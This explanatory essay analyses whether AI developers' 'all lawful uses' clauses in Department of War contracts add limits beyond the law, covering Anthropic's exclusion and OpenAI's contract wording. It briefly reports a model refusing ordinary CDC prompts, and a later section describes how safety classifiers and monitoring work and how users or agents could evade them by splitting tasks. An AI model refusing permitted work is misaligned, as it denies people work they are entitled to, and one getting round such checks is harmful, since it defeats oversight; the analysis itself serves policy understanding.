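# Do AI companies' "all lawful uses" commitments add anything to the law?

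## What an "all lawful uses" clause says and how it spread

An all-lawful-uses clause is a contract term that lets a customer use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. In 2026 the US Department of War made the clause its standard condition for buying AI. (The Department of Defense has used that name since September 2025, although its name in statute is unchanged.) The wording varies slightly between documents, which may say "any lawful use", "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful government purpose".

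Several of the largest American AI developers accepted the clause. Some of them also announced red lines, or uses they publicly say they will not allow, usually mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a human decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the contract itself to prohibit those two uses and refused to sign without the prohibitions. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

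A company that has agreed to every lawful use seems able to refuse only what the law already prohibits. Does its commitment on surveillance or weapons then add anything to the law?

### Four things a commitment can add

A commitment adds something to the law if it does at least one of four things. To see how each works, suppose a tenant rents a flat "for any lawful purpose" and the landlord then adds a term to the lease.

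- **It forbids something lawful.** Smoking at home is legal in most places. The landlord bans it, and the tenant has lost a freedom that the law left alone.
- **It fixes the rules against later change.** The tenant promises to keep the city's quiet hours as they stand on the day of signing. If the city abolishes them next year, the tenant still owes the landlord quiet after eleven.
- **It gives someone new power to enforce.** Until now only the city could punish the tenant for noise. A term that makes a noise offence a ground for eviction lets the landlord act too.
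- **It makes a forbidden use harder to carry out.** The fire code already keeps tenants off the roof. The landlord fits a lock to the roof door.

Each of these counts as an added constraint. They can occur separately. The lock works without any new rule, and the smoking ban may have little effect if the landlord never visits.

A term that merely tells the tenant to obey the law adds much less, but it may add something. Breaking the law now also breaks the lease, and the landlord may gain a right to end it. The value of that right depends on whether she learns what goes on in the flat and how much losing the tenant would cost her.

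The comparison to a tenant fails in one important way, because the customer here is a government department that writes some of the rules it must follow.

### Which rules, and who can change them

Several kinds of rule bear on what the military may do with an AI model, and they have different authors.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches | Congress and the states together, by amendment; courts decide what the text means |
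| Statute | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president alone |
| Department policy | DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The department, without Congress |
| Contract | A company's agreement to supply a model | Both parties, though the government often has special powers to end or alter it |
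| Usage policy | A company's own rules on what customers may do with its models | The company, within what it has promised the customer |
| Model behaviour | A model's refusal of a request | Whoever trains the model and runs the software around it |

Everyone agrees that the Constitution and statutes are law. An executive order binds the agencies under the president, who can revoke it unilaterally. Department policy binds the department's officials and soldiers, but the department can rewrite it. If a company promises only that nobody will use its model in ways that department policy forbids, the promise covers less when the department relaxes the policy, unless the contract ties the promise to the version in force at signing.

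Department policy can change quickly. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. He also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

Congress can remove a rule from the department's control by writing it into statute, and some members have tried. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill in June to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October senators of both parties proposed new reporting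 requirements for large AI contractors.

The military's AI contracts vary in form. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that many appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form that the military uses for prototypes. She explains that these fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, which supplies default clauses and a procedure for disputes. The parties therefore get only the protections they negotiated. A model may also reach military users inside another company's product, as Claude did through Maven, the software company Palantir's targeting and intelligence system. A separate commercial agreement between the two companies may then govern what the developer can insist on.

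A usage policy binds a customer only through a contract. The dispute over Anthropic put the company's policy on the public record, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military version was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

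A model's behaviour can restrict a customer even where the contract does not. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block suspect requests) and other monitoring. The industry calls these safeguards, taken together, a safety stack. In a minor case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals can block uses that break neither the law nor the contract. They can also block an unlawful use before it happens, which a contract clause cannot do.

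### From four prototype agreements to a standard clause

AI companies began loosening their own limits on military work before the department asked them to. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to let others use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

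On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted, through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief the department on where the technology was heading, and to refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

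These agreements did not require Anthropic to give up its two restrictions. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department accepted both in July 2025, and the court record also indicates that they were in force throughout. So when the department later tried to remove the restrictions, it had already been working under them.

It began in the autumn of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a provision allowing use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering.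 Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". On that second argument, some mass surveillance is lawful, so a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit it.

In a January 9 memorandum, Hegseth turned a negotiating position into a general order. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads those words as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful military request limits a lawful military application, whatever causes the refusal.

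The order affects the four kinds of added constraint differently. It plainly rules out a term that forbids something lawful. It is also hard to reconcile with a term that fixes today's rules, because once the rules loosen, such a term would forbid something lawful. Under the order, a company could still obtain a right to enforce the law. It could also build obstacles to unlawful use, provided they never block a lawful use by mistake, which is a hard condition for a classifier to meet.

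Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the account the court treats as undisputed, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly declined on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal in early March.

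Also on February 27, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, includes part of the text. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits on weapons and surveillance that follow refer largely to existing law and department policy. Alongside the text, OpenAI announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It added language on surveillance on March 2, after public criticism, and said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

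The clause also began to spread beyond the military. By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a similar requirement.

### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

The technology publication The Information revealed Google's deal for classified work on April 28, 2026. The news came hours after more than 560 Google employees had published a letter opposing such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source also confirmed an agreement for "all lawful use" to Axios. Google has not released the contract, so outsiders know of its terms only through press accounts, most of which rely on The Information.

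According to those accounts, the department may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces the contract's sentence on the two disputed uses. In it, the parties agree that Google's system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and "should not be used for" either, and the sentence ends "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" expresses an expectation, and a lawyer who wanted a prohibition would write "shall not". It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight qualifies only the weapons or the surveillance too. If it covers both, "should not" does not apply to mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight.

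The contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that this makes Google's contract the more permissive of the two. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reported wording is complete, it seems to contain none of the four kinds of added constraint. Google described the work as support for national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and the defence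 of critical infrastructure.

Much less is public about xAI. It agreed to supply models for classified use before Google did, but the wording of the agreement has not been released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his employees he assumed xAI would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", but a competitor's guess is not evidence of the terms. The Intercept obtained an OpenAI amendment of February 27 with a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. None of the released xAI or Google documents has such a section, but the government had not yet handed over those two companies' contracts for classified networks, where one would expect to find it.

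On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list as the owner of xAI, which it had bought in February. Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement the same day, "for lawful use". Neither announcement mentions any use that the companies had ruled out.

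The eight companies do not all sell the same thing, so the clause probably means something different for each. NVIDIA is best known for chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing, so much of what these three supply may involve no model of their own whose behaviour could be disputed. Reflection, a startup, makes what DW calls open-source AI. A customer can run such a model on its own machines, where the developer has no safety stack in place unless the customer chooses to keep one.

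### Where matters stand in December 2026

Hegseth's 180-day deadline for putting the clause into contracts passed in July. Of the four companies that won prototype awards in 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI now supply classified networks. Michael told reporters in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of that month. Maven users had already switched, and he said they preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as concluding that the department should never again depend on a single model. With several suppliers, the department has less reason to give way when one of them asks for a restriction.

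Anthropic's exclusion is still before the courts, which have so far split. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one, under a different statute, by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

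## The case that the clause only repeats the law

OpenAI has published part of its agreement with the department, while Google and xAI have released none of theirs. The published text is therefore the best available evidence of whether limits written next to an all-lawful-uses clause restrict anything. Within days, several people who had read it closely concluded that OpenAI's limits did not.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the text lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes. The end." The only other real restriction he found was that the department must follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, and Luke Versweyveld, a specialist in contract law, who together founded the company Virgil Law, quote his comment in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*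 (2026). They reached the same view by going through the weapons paragraph phrase by phrase. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, was more tentative. He was still trying to work out the terms, but increasingly thought that they did not substantively restrict the department.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said that the published text amounted to "all lawful use" plus a string of phrases that did little "except as window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, endorsed the remark. Carson has a stake in the matter, since he co-founded a political fund that campaigns for AI safety regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic. Gao, if anything, had an interest in defending the text because he worked for OpenAI.

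*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the longest version of the argument. Its writers are not lawyers, but they checked their reading with an expert in national security law.

On these critics' reading, the department could honour every sentence that OpenAI published in February and still do anything lawful with the model, so they need not assume that it would break its word.

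### The February text on weapons and high-stakes decisions

The excerpt that OpenAI published on February 28 begins by permitting the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld find that none of these three qualifications narrows the permission. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful". "Operational requirements" are whatever the department's operations require. The protocols are the vaguest of the three, because no established protocols for such systems exist yet and the military could write them itself. OpenAI could argue that some existing practice counts as "well-established", but it would have to show which one.

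Four restrictions come after the permission, and each has a condition attached.

| Restricted use | Condition in the contract |
|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons independently | "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Taking over other high-stakes decisions | those "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" |
| "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | "as consistent with these authorities" |
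| Law enforcement inside the United States | "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law" |

If the tenant's lease bans dogs only where city rules forbid them, it never stops her from keeping a dog that the city allows. Where the city forbids dogs, she could not have kept one anyway, and where it allows them, the ban does not apply. Without the condition about city rules, the lease would ban dogs even where the city allows them.

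The restriction on weapons has the same form, which Howard and Versweyveld describe as a constraint followed by a carve-out. It covers a drone that selects and attacks targets without a human decision only if some rule requires human control over that drone, in which case the department was already bound to provide it. Otherwise, the general permission covers the drone. Department policy does not ban such weapons, and DoD Directive 3000.09 sets a procedure for approving them. OpenAI's public red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems," is not limited to cases where a rule requires human control.

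The contract also falls short of OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI system that reads through data bought from companies and gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which it considers lawful today. The contract would restrict such scoring only if some existing rule required an official to approve the scores.

The cancelling is not quite complete, because the condition mentions "Department policy" as well as law. If a directive forbids a use that no statute forbids, a bare permission for all lawful purposes might allow that use, while the restriction makes it a breach of contract. OpenAI then has grounds to object to what would otherwise be the department's internal affair. This is the third kind of added constraint, a new power to enforce. Bullock's point about policy suggests that this power may add little, since the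 department can rewrite the directive or have its Barrier Removal Board waive it.

Another sentence in the paragraph cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing the directive's requirements, not as a promise by either party. That seems a little harsh, since "must" in a contract usually marks a duty. But even if the sentence does create a duty, it is a duty to test weapons, which the department already had. The date matters mainly to a separate dispute over whether the contract holds the department to the 2023 version.

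Astral Codex Ten also makes a weaker argument, that the later restrictions do not automatically override the opening permission. Courts generally give a specific term more weight than a general one, so a flat ban on autonomous weapons would have a good chance of surviving beside "all lawful purposes". The problem for OpenAI is that the published text contains no flat ban.

### The February text on surveillance and policing

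The paragraph on intelligence first requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333, and department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The department must already follow all of these. The order and the directives are the executive's own rules, so citing them may give OpenAI the same weak right to object as the reference to department policy does.

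The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" arguably doesn't cover a programme that has rules, and almost any government programme operates under some rule. The words "as consistent with these authorities" weaken the ban further, because they seem to let the listed laws determine which monitoring is acceptable. Those laws have not prevented large-scale surveillance. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA.

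The restriction on policing has the clearest exception of the four. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law, and the contract permits whatever that act and other laws permit.

OpenAI's own account partly supports the critics. It said that the department "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal", and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use does not include it. If so, OpenAI obtained a shared statement of what the law already forbids. Such a statement has some value, provided both parties mean the same thing by mass surveillance. Rozenshtein doubts that the legal meaning is close to the ordinary one. He told The Atlantic, for *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026), that plenty of what normal people would call automated mass surveillance is not illegal.

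OpenAI's own staff may have misjudged what the law allows. A user of X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* contrasts her answer with a declassified government report from 2022, which describes federal agencies, including the Defense Department, collecting such data. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If OpenAI believed the law already prohibited this, it would have seen little need to prohibit it in the contract.

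### The addition of March 2

OpenAI went back to the department within days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance, as TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* (2026) reports. OpenAI and the department then added two sentences.

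The first sentence says nobody may use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. The second gives the department's understanding that this limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

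These last words are the best candidate in either text for a limit that goes beyond the law. Government bodies can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and have AI analyse it, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). A contract that stops the department from using OpenAI's models for this would forbid something the law allows.

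Carson granted as much in a post that thezvi reprints in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He wrote that the language would go beyond current law and add a needed restriction if the department applied it in good faith. Legal experts who spoke to The Atlantic also thought that the update at least implied limits beyond existing law. The critics' case against the February text therefore has to be made again from the new wording.

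The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the parties are banning domestic surveillance and noting that the ban fits the law, or that they are banning it only so far as the law does. On the second reading, the clause has the same effect as the February form. Tillipman finds the text unclear but leans towards the second reading. She thinks the structure of the agreement points to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies, so the phrase doesn't create an independent prohibition.

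A fair objection is that courts prefer to read a contract so that every phrase has some effect. If the ban covered only what the law already prohibits, the mention of commercially acquired data would have very little effect, because buying and using such data is largely lawful. The parties presumably added that mention for a reason, and they did so days after the public had complained about this gap.

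**"Intentionally" and "deliberate."** Intelligence agencies distinguish intended collection from "incidental" collection, which can include data they knew they would pick up about people they weren't targeting. An agency that gathers a huge volume of data to watch foreigners, for example, knows that it will also collect data about Americans. Laperruque applies this distinction to purchased data. US Special Operations Command once bought location records generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of those users were Americans, the military acquired location records for nearly a million Americans, arguably without any deliberate tracking.

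An older episode shows how an adverb can obscure what an agency does. The Intercept recalls that in 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Under oath, Clapper answered no, then added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

Tillipman expects a similar argument over OpenAI's contract. In her view, compliance could come to depend on how an official describes a task rather than on what the model produces, and the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests either a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures to control such results. The published text has neither. Still, the qualifier does not excuse an analyst who types in an American's name, because that act is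 deliberate whatever the department's reason for buying the data. It weakens the ban most when officials use a model to sort through a large dataset without looking for anyone in particular.

Carson's main objection concerns the word "surveillance", and it applies even when an analyst types in a name. He imagined himself as an "evil" general counsel of the department looking for a way round the clause. The contract cites FISA, which treats surveillance roughly as using a device to acquire the contents of communications, so this lawyer would argue that running purchased location records through a model is only data analysis. Laperruque notes that the government has long argued this way about its own databases. It counts the original collection as surveillance, but not a later search for a particular American.

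"Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for Carson's lawyer, since neither is an established legal term. He would argue that both imply something that continues over time, and that tracking also requires a particular target. A single query, such as a search for people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York, would then be neither tracking nor monitoring.

OpenAI would have two good answers. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract uses a different phrase. The added sentence also covers the "use" of commercially acquired data as well as its purchase, which makes little sense if analysing such data can never count as surveillance. Even Carson's hostile reading leaves part of the ban in place. Under his reading, the contract permits searches that have no particular target and do not persist. It would still forbid following a named American's phone for weeks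 through bought location data, because that has a target and persists.

The Atlantic asked OpenAI to define these terms and received no definitions. Two other phrases also need definitions. "Personal or identifiable" may not cover much of what data brokers sell, such as records with the names removed, even where a model could work out who the people are. "U.S. persons and nationals" may leave out many immigrants.

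Carson also found it odd to write that "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit these things, instead of writing that the limit prohibits them. This worry seems smaller than the others, because a party cannot easily disown an understanding of a term that it has put into a contract, and thezvi argues that putting it there makes it potentially enforceable.

### The exclusion of the NSA

Along with the new sentences, OpenAI announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. The law does not stop the NSA from using commercial AI models, so this would clearly add a constraint. It would also avoid most of the problems with definitions, because it depends on who uses the model and not on what counts as surveillance. Laperruque calls the restriction meaningful, given how much data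 these agencies buy and the powers they have under FISA.

But OpenAI has published no contract language for this provision. The Intercept quotes Carson as doubting that it is in the contract at all, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as work for the war against Iran. Rozenshtein objected that a real exclusion would appear in the contract and not in a tweet.

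If the provision exists, it may not last. OpenAI stated that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds like a lighter step. Mulligan added that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

The exclusion's reach is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten counts nine intelligence agencies in the department, including the NSA. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could have another unit run its queries. These are practical questions because OpenAI also works close to the excluded agencies. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, reports that the company had an active contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber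 Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, but it has long shared a leader with the NSA.

### The parts nobody outside has read

All of these readings rest on a few paragraphs. A term elsewhere in a contract can define a word narrowly, suspend a restriction or let one party decide what the restriction means. Unpublished terms could also make the restrictions stronger. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, and he listed all three without conditions. However, "reflects" is vague, and he did not quote the terms.

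Two pieces of indirect evidence support the critics. First, Howard and Versweyveld reason that a company defending its contract in public would choose the passages that best support its case. If OpenAI had a flat ban on autonomous weapons, it would probably have published that instead of the conditional one, unless the department objected. Second, according to thezvi, the department insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. It seems unlikely that it would have given this up in its deal with OpenAI a few days later. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that OpenAI's contract simply permitted "all lawful use", though he wrote this before the addition and his own department is not a party to the contract. He also said that the government intended to honour the contract as written.

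Even the government's lawyers have had trouble identifying the final text. The records released to The Intercept included a version that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed to its reporters that this was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after some days told them it was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the department removed it. At the time of the report, neither had supplied the correct document. The parties also changed the surveillance terms within three days of announcing the deal, and they could change them again without telling anyone.

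### Which phrases add something

The February text adds to the law only where it refers to the executive's own rules. If "lawful" alone would not have covered department policy, the directives and Executive Order 12333, then naming them makes them terms that OpenAI can invoke. OpenAI can invoke them only while those rules remain in force.

The March wording on commercially acquired data adds the most to the law if "consistent with applicable laws" merely introduces the ban. It then forbids the deliberate use of OpenAI's models to watch Americans through bought data, a broad and largely lawful practice. On Carson's hostile reading, it forbids only sustained tracking of particular people. If the opening phrase limits the ban to what the law already prohibits, the wording forbids nothing new. Carson's reading seems the safest to rely on, because it would withstand an unfriendly lawyer's challenge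 and still give the wording some effect.

If the contract excludes the intelligence agencies, that exclusion would add a limit beyond the law, however the contract is interpreted. The March addition concerns only surveillance, so the critics' original argument still holds for weapons. No published wording forbids an autonomous weapon that the law and department policy allow.

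## OpenAI's case that technical safeguards enforce its limits

In the post that made its contract wording public, OpenAI presented that wording as one of several layers of protection. The company also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, supplies its models only through the cloud, runs classifiers on their use, and has staff with security clearances working with the military. If these other layers work, the gaps that critics found in the contract matter less.

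OpenAI claimed its agreement had "more guardrails" than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. It argued that other developers had reduced or removed their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which work only if the customer follows them. OpenAI said it would not give the department models with "guardrails off", and that it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready.

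If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, they would make a forbidden use harder to carry out, which is one of the four things a commitment can add to the law. They could also block some lawful uses, which most of the published wording cannot do.

### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a military analyst gives the model a file of phone location records that the department bought from a broker. She asks for the home address of everyone who attended a certain protest in Denver. Buying and analysing such records is largely lawful. OpenAI has not described its classified system in detail, but safeguards of this type usually work in roughly this order:

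1. The request travels over the classified network to a model in a data centre. The analyst has no copy of the model, so she cannot alter it.
2. A classifier scores the request. The software blocks it if the score is high, and may let it through but flag it for review if the score is middling.
3. The model may refuse the request itself, because OpenAI trained it to decline such tasks.
4. If the model answers, another classifier checks the answer and can withhold it.
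5. A flagged exchange goes to an OpenAI employee with a clearance, who can look for a pattern, tighten the classifier or complain to the department.

None of these steps depends on the search being unlawful. If OpenAI built its classifiers around its public red line on surveillance, those classifiers could block the search even if the contract allows it. The safety stack may also cover more than the red lines, since OpenAI says it includes "these principles and others".

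### Whether a weapon needs the model on board

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment", which means running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone, instead of in a distant data centre. There is good reason to think a weapon that has to work alone in its last seconds needs software on board, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that waits for a data centre to reply may lose a moving target. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones, whose machine-learning software ran on Nvidia chips.

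However, choosing a target is a different job from steering a weapon towards it. The United States has flown armed drones over satellite links for more than two decades, with pilots thousands of miles away. A model in a data centre could go through sensor reports, pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone that flies itself with another company's software. If nobody had to approve the choice, OpenAI's model would be directing an autonomous weapon from the cloud. Language models already do some of this work under human command. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

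The cloud restriction therefore rules out one way of building an autonomous weapon but leaves another open. It does even less to limit surveillance, because anyone searching a large dataset would use a data centre anyway. OpenAI's answers seem to reflect this. The company cites the restriction when explaining why its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but not when explaining why they cannot carry out mass surveillance.

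Keeping the model in the cloud mainly helps by protecting the other safeguards. A customer with its own copy of a model could remove the classifiers or retrain the model until it stopped refusing. In the cloud, OpenAI can keep its safeguards running and update them when someone finds a way past them. This protection depends on what counts as cloud, but the published contract text defines neither "cloud" nor "edge", and a server on a warship could arguably be either.

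### What a classifier can tell from a request

OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. But a classifier relies almost entirely on the text that passes through the system, and each red line depends partly on facts outside that text.

| Red line | What the text may contain | What the text may leave out |
|---|---|---|
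| Mass domestic surveillance | Phone identifiers, locations, a request to match or rank them | Whether the people are Americans, and how many others the department is tracking |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Sensor reports, a request to choose or rank targets | Whether a person decides before the weapon fires |
| High-stakes automated decisions | A personal file, a request for a score | Whether an official reviews the score before acting on it |

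An analyst tracking a foreign spy ring and one tracking protesters might both upload a table of phone identifiers and ask which phones were in the same place at the same time. OpenAI could make users state their purpose, or apply different rules to different military units. But it would still have to trust much of what it was told, because it cannot easily check claims about a secret mission.

Users can also split a job into harmless-looking parts. One request cleans up a table, another matches phones to addresses, and a third sorts the results by how often each phone appears. An AI agent may divide the work like this without anyone meaning to evade a safeguard. OpenAI would have to keep records of requests and analyse them together to notice the pattern, but the published text does not give it a right to do that on a classified network.

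A strictly set classifier would stop the Denver search, but it might also stop the hunt for the spy ring, the kind of work the department bought the model for. OpenAI's post contains no error rates or test results that would show how strictly the company has set it.

Classifiers work best on blatant requests. If a user names an American journalist and asks for a daily log of her movements, the text alone leaves little doubt that the request is for surveillance. A classifier that misses many careful users can still deter careless ones, because a flagged request may leave a record.

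### The staff with clearances

People could supply some of the context that a classifier lacks. OpenAI promised that engineers with clearances would help the government use its models, and that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would be "in the loop". In military usage, a human in the loop normally approves an action before the machine takes it. OpenAI says its researchers will "help improve systems over time", but does not say they will approve actions.

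Under a February 27 contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. An engineer posted there would probably learn far more about how the military uses the model than Anthropic could, because Anthropic had no direct view of such use.

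But the engineer's job in the released text is to make the system useful, and doing that job well gives the engineer reasons not to obstruct the customer. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies' close integration with the department "casts some doubt" on the limits they say they have set. She was talking about all the companies with prototype agreements, not only OpenAI.

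Secrecy also means that an engineer who discovers a misuse may describe it only to people with a clearance and a need to know, who might not include the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. The amendment's redacted "System Oversight" section may address this problem. It could give OpenAI's staff a right to inspect records of use, or give the department a right to inspect OpenAI's work.

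### When the department says that a blocked use is lawful

Suppose a classifier blocks the Denver search. The department objects that the search is lawful and that its contract lets it use the system "for all lawful purposes".

OpenAI could answer that allowing all lawful uses of a model does not oblige it to supply a model that will perform every lawful task. A landlord who rents out a shop "for any lawful purpose" must let the tenant open a bakery, but does not have to install ovens. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff, while the deal was still under negotiation, that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refused a task. He also said that OpenAI would control how the safeguards worked, which models it deployed and where it deployed them.

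The department could reply that the model is able to do the search, and that OpenAI is using a classifier to block a use it dislikes. In his January memorandum, Hegseth demanded models free from constraints on lawful military uses, which suggests that the department would argue this way.

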